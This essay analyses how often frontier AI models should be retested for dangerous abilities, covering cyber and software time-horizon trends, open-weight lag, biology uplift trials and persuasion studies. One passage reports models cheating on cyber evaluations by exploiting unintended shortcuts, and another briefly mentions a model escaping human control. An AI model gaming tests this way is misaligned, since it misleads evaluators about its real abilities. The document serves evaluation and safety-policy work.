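The closest evidence comes from the coding results that Liu and colleagues audited. In five cases, a team submitted the same combination of scaffold and model on different dates. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, a range of 23 percentage points. In the other four cases, the scores differed by 2.6 to 8.2 points.

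The EPAM result shows that a team can greatly improve a scaffold around what is nominally the same model, but it may overstate drift. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the leaderboard's labels do not always include a date, so some of the increase could come from different weights. The problems are also public, so a team can improve its scaffold on the same tasks used to score it. The smaller changes are hard to interpret too, since repeated runs of the same system would differ somewhat by chance. Resubmission changed the score by a median of 5.4 points. Switching to a different scaffold changed the typical model's score by 15.6 points, so comparing scaffolds at one date is a poor substitute for measuring progress over time.

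The model itself changed between AISI's two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic provided a newer checkpoint for the second round. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier checkpoint. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

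The weights had changed, so this was not elicitation drift. A rule requiring a retest of each new checkpoint would have caught the improvement without an estimate of how fast cyber ability rises.

### Where gains are large, small or unmeasured

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. If so, telling a model whether it was right should help too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. On very hard academic questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with that feedback and by 9 without it. In software engineering, the gains were closer, at 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On three other benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect. Feedback therefore explains only part of why some domains gain more than others.

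The type of task also matters within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack tasks with the kind of investigations a company's security team carries out. Success at attacking kept rising as the models' budgets grew, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls. Larger budgets may therefore help attackers more than defenders, and a developer that tested only attack or only defense would miss this.

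For autonomy, the closest evidence comes from software engineering, where the gain depends heavily on the starting point. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two coding benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found that models gained little beyond the budgets testers already use. Nearly doubling the budget on one of those benchmarks, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, added only 0.3 percentage points. Together with METR's scaffold comparison, these results suggest that a well-equipped coding test leaves a fairly small initial gap. They do not show that the gap will stay small, and performance on coding tasks is weak evidence of other autonomous abilities, such as acquiring money or avoiding detection.

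In biology, removing refusals and adding a browser made a large difference, but more computing did not. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model answer the same question and took the most common answer, which did not improve results on two tests of practical laboratory knowledge. These were written tests, however, and no experiment appears to have measured how much more an unchanged model could help people in a laboratory a year after its release. Such a study would need new volunteers each time, and it would be hard to separate the volunteers' own skill with AI from improvements in prompts and tools.

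Persuasion is the risk with the least evidence on drift. Prompting can affect how persuasive a model is, but no study appears to have tracked how an unchanged model's persuasiveness changes as people find better prompts or give it more information about its audience. Without such a measurement, a developer has no basis for claiming that persuasion needs retesting more or less often than cyber.

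## How fast cyber and autonomous abilities are rising

Several groups have measured how fast abilities rise from one leading model to the next, but nobody has measured how fast a single model's abilities change after release. The groups have the most data on cyberattack and software engineering, because computers can score both kinds of task automatically. Software engineering is the usual stand-in for autonomy. A developer who wanted a separate re-evaluation interval for each risk domain would probably start from these figures.

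### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI. The geometric mean of their successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person, becomes the length of the task. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. One way to write such a curve is:

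P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If Larch has an h of 4 hours and a k of 1, it completes half of four-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore four hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%.

Researchers find the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the longest horizon that any model had reached at each date. If the longest horizon rises from 30 minutes to 4 hours in 15 months, it has doubled three times, or once every 5 months. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to data on models from 2019 to early 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

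The horizon is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and never solved another third. A model whose horizon is well below a capability threshold may already be reliable at some tasks above that threshold, so testers need to look at which tasks it solves as well as how long they are.

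### The cyber estimates

AISI applies this method to tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. At the 80% reliability AISI uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it does not appear to have published a new doubling time since.

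The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each of the earlier models in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check cannot reveal a problem with the tasks, which are the same for every model. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Overall, AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

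Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that models' time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

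Lyptus's two figures come from the same data, but starting later shortens the doubling time by about 40%. A similar difference in period could explain part of AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7, if its November estimate gave more weight to older models. A developer who cites a doubling time therefore has to say which period it covers.

Horizons from different studies are even harder to compare than rates. Peters's June 2025 study, which Lyptus extended, found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of the time. Going from 6 minutes to Lyptus's three hours would imply nearly five doublings in about eight months, or one every 1.6 months, which is much faster than either study found within its own tasks. Peters let each model try each task only once and relied heavily on AI help to estimate how long people would take.

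Cheating can also distort the results of cyber tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through a shortcut the designers overlooked gets credit for a skill it may not have. If newer models do this more often, the measured trend will be too steep. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and its reviewers rescore them.

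### Models that reach the top of the test

Estimating a time horizon requires both successes and failures. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. With so few failures, the fitted curve could fall to 80% success almost anywhere beyond the longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. A perfect score on six tasks is also weak evidence of mastery. A model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six that AISI happened to choose.

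METR has had the same difficulty with software. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. By February, METR (2026) considered the larger set nearly saturated as well, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

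Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how hard it is to measure the speed of AI progress with a saturated test. In mid-January Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, these estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling time of about two and a half years at the low end and about three weeks at the high end. The uncertainty is somewhat smaller than this range suggests, because METR (2026) notes that errors for different models tend to go in the same direction.

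Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. AISI expects models to use billions of tokens on work that takes a person a week. At the price AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 per 100 million tokens, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost about $850, and six attempts at one task would cost about $5,100. Paying experts to spend a week on the task would add to the cost.

METR released new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities used in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

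When a released model saturates a test, its developer has reason to act before the next scheduled evaluation. If Larch got into all 40 practice networks, repeating the test in six months could not show any further rise in its ability. Its developer would need harder tests or would have to assume that Larch had crossed the threshold.

### Whether cyber and autonomy need separate schedules

METR's software trend is close to the cyber trends. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the software time horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that success on hour-long software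 tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%.

The last column of this table applies the buffer rule to each estimate, with a buffer of one doubling and one month to react.

| Ability | Period | Doubling time | Longest interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 3.7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 8.8 months | The Decoder |
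| Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.7 months | The Decoder |
| Software | Since 2019 | 7 months | 6 months | METR |
| Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 3.2 months | AISI |

Since late 2024, cyber and software have differed by half a month, which is less than the full month between the two recent cyber estimates. On this evidence, the difference in speed is not a good reason for a developer to test cyber and software at separate intervals. If it tested both every 3.2 months, it would test cyber about two weeks earlier than necessary.

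The two trends may be similar because they depend on the same skills. Long attacks and long programming tasks both require a model to make a plan, run code, notice mistakes and try again. AISI cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through a simulated attack lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If long plans are the problem, progress in software would be a useful warning of progress in cyber. But the similarity comes partly from the choice of tasks, because METR's set includes some cybersecurity tasks and both groups favour self-contained tasks with a clear right answer.

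Particular skills can still diverge from the average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, examined a Chinese model released in July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. But when tested on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A shared schedule for cyber and software would therefore still need separate tests of the most dangerous skills.

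Autonomy also covers more than software. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A model that could escape human control and keep itself running would probably need good judgement as well as programming skill, so this risk may be growing more slowly than the software trend suggests.

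Domains differ much more in how capable models are than in how fast they improve. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with very different time horizons. *Cross-domain time horizon*, an early version of that comparison, put the horizon for operating a computer through its screen at about a hundredth of the horizon for software, mathematics contests or scientific knowledge. That gap is about 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every 4.5 months, computer use is about two and a half years behind.

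A model's different distances from its thresholds are a better argument for separate test dates. Suppose Larch is one doubling below its cyber threshold and three doublings below its autonomy threshold, and both abilities double every 4.5 months. If the developer needs a month to react, it has to test cyber again within 3.5 months but can wait 12.5 months for autonomy. Each new result changes these dates, so a permanent rule of testing cyber every quarter and autonomy every year would be wrong as soon as autonomy got close to its threshold.

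### Keeping the rate up to date

A schedule that relies on an estimated rate can leave a test months late if the estimate is revised, as AISI's was. Suppose a developer tested Larch in mid-November 2025 and, having no measure of Larch's own drift, used AISI's figure of 8 months. The buffer rule would have put the next test in mid-June 2026. Under AISI's February figure of 4.7 months, the test was due in early March. If the developer had not reviewed the rate until the June test, that test would have been more than three months late.

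A separate schedule for each domain therefore needs a rule for changing its intervals. A cautious developer could review how fast abilities are rising every quarter, and whenever a new model does much better than the trend predicts. The developer would bring the next test forward as soon as the estimated doubling time fell, but would wait for a second estimate to confirm a rise before changing the schedule. If the test was saturated, as AISI's was by May, the developer would switch to a short fixed interval until it had harder tasks. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so reviews this frequent are feasible.

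A uniform six-month schedule needs no such rule, but it can become unsafe without anyone noticing. The fall in AISI's estimate would have made six months too long. The rate may have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

The rate at which time horizons grow may be less uncertain than the starting horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, more than a one-doubling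 buffer would cover. By contrast, a 10% error in a 4.2-month doubling time would change the re-evaluation interval by less than two weeks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether more skilled people had done METR's harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

Each doubling of a time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 software tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Larch's alarm were at 10 minutes and its threshold at 20, a small improvement could take a model from one to the other. A buffer between four and eight hours would give more protection. Nobody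 appears to have repeated this analysis for cyber. If the same pattern holds there, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon is in the range where doublings come easily.

### What the frontier means for older models

None of these trends measures elicitation drift, because each point on a trend is a different model. AISI also tests every model with a simple scaffold, so its trend leaves out any gains from better scaffolds.

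The frontier still affects the risk from older models, mainly because open-weight models follow it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. It matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in simulated network attacks. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months, the same as its doubling time since 2024, so by its measure open models were one doubling behind.

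If Larch was among the best closed models when it came out in January, an open model with similar cyber ability would probably become available for anyone to download between May and August. Its users could remove the safeguards, and nobody could monitor them or withdraw the copies. A criminal whom Larch's developer had banned could switch to the open model. By the reasoning Google uses to judge a release, Larch would then add much less risk than it did in January, even if its score had gone up.

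For misuse in cyberattacks, retesting a closed model may therefore be most valuable in its first few months. A uniform six-month schedule could put the first retest after open models had caught up. Larch could still add risk after that if it was easier to use, or if new scaffolds helped it more than they helped open models. The total danger to companies would also be higher than in January, because more people would have the ability and they would face fewer safeguards. When an equally capable open model appears, Larch's developer should reassess the risk, but it may not need to test Larch again.

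The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the older closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse in the long simulated attacks, so this saving applies mainly to shorter tasks.

The lag could grow again, since AISI cautions that its figure can't be used to predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but the best closed models now succeed in six or seven of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success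 in ten, but repeated failures would be riskier against a real company than in the simulated network, which has no defenders.

AISI measured the lag between open models and the frontier only for cyber, and says its results do not extend to other abilities. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they may be closer to the frontier than it found.

A developer that releases its model's weights cannot withdraw the model in response to a retest. It can still warn companies and governments about the model's new abilities, but any safety buffer has to cover the model's drift for as long as people keep using it. The developer would therefore have to do its most demanding elicitation before release and use a much larger buffer than a developer that can still restrict access.

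## Trials with people in biology and persuasion

The strongest evidence about biology and persuasion comes from randomised trials with people, because a computer can score a simulated network attack but not a beginner's laboratory work or a voter's change of mind. Each repeat needs new participants, and in biology one trial can take months.

An uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one that can use only the internet and one that can also use the model. If 12 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with Larch and 6 of 100 complete it without, Larch has doubled the success rate. Without the internet-only group, the researchers might have credited Larch with all 12 successes.

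A written test is faster and cheaper than a trial with people, but it is only a proxy for one. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and what to do when experiments go wrong. In a METR (2026) essay, a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test's questions in their own specialities. So o3 could answer an expert's well-posed question, but a beginner might not know what to ask or be able to carry out the answer by hand.

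Scores from different versions of the test are not interchangeable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107.

### Beginners on paper and at the bench

Two studies published in February 2026 gave beginners the same generation of AI models and reached very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners written and computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

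Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance.

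The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A pooled analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This interval ends almost exactly where Zhang and colleagues' begins, but their ratio concerns correct answers and this one concerns completed laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such estimates directly. A developer therefore cannot assume that a fourfold gain in correct answers predicts a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

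The laboratory trial could have missed a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

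For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. A repeat that used partial progress as its main outcome would need fewer people, but people can get further through the procedure without producing a virus.

Part of the gap between results on paper and results in the laboratory may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. More use alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

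The result surprised the people best placed to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median virologist expected 40%. After seeing the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts with only test scores to go on would have overestimated the danger from these models.

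### Developers' own trials

Developers usually run much shorter trials that end with a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

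*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift in Anthropic's trial of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. It gives only descriptive statistics for these ratios, and the groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference between the two models. It also lists two trials of hands-on laboratory work. One, with 8 people, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with 10, found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

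In April 2026 Anthropic reported two further uplift trials, both using Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, people who used the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People made fewer errors with the older Opus model than with the newer one, so a developer should not assume that each release helps people more than the last.

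These trials are fast enough to run before a release, but they resemble the written tests more than the laboratory trial, because graders judge a written plan and nobody has to make it work.

These trials also depend on who takes part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. A trial with beginners provides little evidence about novel weapons, where the concern is that a model could replace scarce experts. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

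### How old the results were when they came out

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month the paper came out, so the results were for models that were already being replaced.

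Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to see whether the age of the models mattered. They looked at a task in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting work at the bench. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

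The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

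Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them in one respect, since 55% of the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than its designers expected.

The forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat, so the best trial of uplift in biology is still one that tested models now more than a year old.

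Badly written prompts also reduced the older models' performance much more, so there may be room for elicitation drift as people learn to write better prompts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasion experiments are larger and much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

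Larger models were more persuasive. On average, ten times as much training compute added 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Other changes can be expressed as compute-equivalent gains, the measure Davidson and colleagues used for elicitation techniques. A change that adds g points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(g/1.59).

| Change | Added persuasion | Equivalent increase in compute |
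|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 points | About 160-fold |
| Open-weight model with another model choosing its best reply | 2.32 points | About 29-fold |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 points | About 28-fold |
| Information about the person | 0.43 points | Less than 2-fold |

These conversions are rough. The 160-fold figure could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900, even if we count only the uncertainty in the effect of compute. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods. Size therefore mattered less than post-training and prompting, but more than personalisation, the technique that worries many critics of political AI.

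A schedule based on training compute would miss most of these gains in persuasion. A fourfold increase in compute, the trigger in Anthropic's early policies, corresponds to less than one point of added persuasion. The newer GPT-4o added 3.5 points with roughly the same compute, so it would not have triggered a retest under that rule, but retesting each new checkpoint would have detected the gain.

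The other changes in the table can happen without new weights. Any user can ask for facts and evidence on the day of release, so a good test includes that prompt from the start. Choosing the best reply takes more work, because the researchers had to train a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but it added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. If this pattern holds, elicitation drift in persuasion is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones.

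A year later, many of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

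The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A developer could therefore make a product more or less persuasive by changing the length of its replies. Under a schedule for persuasion, such a change should trigger re-evaluation even if the weights are the same.

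These experiments may overstate the effect of AI in ordinary life, because the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot. But a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained.

### Whether persuasion belongs among catastrophic risks

The largest developers disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI tracked it in the 2023 beta version of its framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, but dropped it in April 2025 from the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new rules require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. It must meet all five criteria to be tracked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.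 OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025).

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

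Difficulty of measurement is no longer a good reason to leave persuasion out, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's advantage over elite debaters to within about 1.5 points. OpenAI has a better case for leaving it out on grounds of severity and immediacy. A ten-point shift after one conversation is far from catastrophic, and the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches, which no test of the model alone can measure.

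But even if the harm builds up slowly, as Google argues, it still warrants testing, though less urgently. OpenAI's investigations can find campaigns that use its products, but they cannot show whether a new checkpoint is unusually persuasive before a campaign uses it. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for persuasion, but the company tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The question is partly settled for developers that follow the EU code, which requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

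### What trials cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four people more than a year. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. So a trial is not unusually expensive compared with writing a good test, but once a test is written, developers can run it on each new model for very little money. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

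For a single developer, the cost would still rule out frequent trials. At $1.9 million per trial and Larch's expected loss rate of $4,000 a month, the square-root rule gives a best interval of about 31 months. Trials every six months would make sense only if the loss rate were about $106,000 a month. If ten developers with Larch's loss rate shared each trial, the interval would fall to just under 10 months. METR favours pooling and says most of the costs are fixed, although each additional model would need enough of its own participants.

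Persuasion trials cost far less. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 510 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference, such as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, so at £12 an hour the participants' time would cost about £2,900. Staff and recruitment would add to that, but a developer could afford to run such a trial on every major checkpoint.

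### Cheap tests first, then a trial

Biology trials with people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so METR proposes running them about twice a year and using written tests on each model in between. The trials would show how informative the test scores are. A developer could add a rule that the next trial happens sooner if the scores rise enough.

The rise in a model's score since the last trial would be a more useful trigger for a new trial than a fixed score. If a rule required a trial whenever a model beat experts at virology, o3 would have met it in early 2025 and many models would have met it since, so the rule would no longer distinguish one model from another.

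Suppose Larch scores 40% on a set of biology tests, and a trial finds that 5% of beginners succeed with its help. Its successor scores 55%, and 8% of beginners succeed. The success rate has risen 0.2 percentage points for each additional point on the tests. If the developer's threshold is a 15% success rate, a straight line through these results would reach it at a test score of 90%. Two trials are too few to trust that line, so a cautious developer might run the next trial when a model scores 65%.

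Because a trial takes months, the developer also needs a plan for the meantime. In the laboratory trial, nearly eight months passed between the first session and the paper. If a developer waited that long for results and then took a month to add safeguards, a one-doubling buffer would be enough only if ability took more than nine months to double. The developer should therefore strengthen safeguards as soon as the scores reach the trigger, and use the trial to decide whether to keep them. METR similarly advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. It limits its proposal to releases a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

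### Where cheap tests would have misled

The 2025 laboratory trial is the easiest case for this arrangement. Written tests suggested that AI could help beginners a lot, but the trial found that it helped them little. A developer following the arrangement would have paid for a trial and kept extra safeguards for some months without clearly needing them. This mistake is tolerable because it costs money and inconveniences users but doesn't expose anyone to more danger.

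Tests that understate an ability are more dangerous than those that overstate it, because a low score can mean the developer never orders the trial. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot. All three attempts in a real laboratory worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers showed the model its error messages in the laboratory until the instructions ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. Testers could avoid understating the ability by giving the model the same feedback in simulation, much as a better scaffold raises scores on cyber tests.

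A test can also be too easy to show an improvement. On long virology tasks, Claude Mythos Preview only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, but people who used Mythos Preview to write protocols made about a third fewer critical errors than those who used Opus 4.6. Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test, in which a model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow. No published trial appears to have measured whether models that score higher on these tests help people more.

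Since persuasion trials are cheap, it would be safer to measure persuasion directly than to estimate it from the number of factual claims a model makes, which a computer can count. Across the prompts in the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Choosing the best replies from open-weight models added 1.15 claims per conversation, which predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. A developer that relied on the count would have missed most of that gain.

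No test of a model alone can detect that people have become better at using it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat the beginners they were helping, so beginners could improve a great deal while the model's own score stayed the same. Only a trial held on a set date, whatever the scores, would detect this improvement. If each biology trial also included a group using the model from the previous trial, researchers could compare that group's uplift with the earlier result. The difference would be a first estimate of elicitation drift in biology, separate from the progress of newer models.

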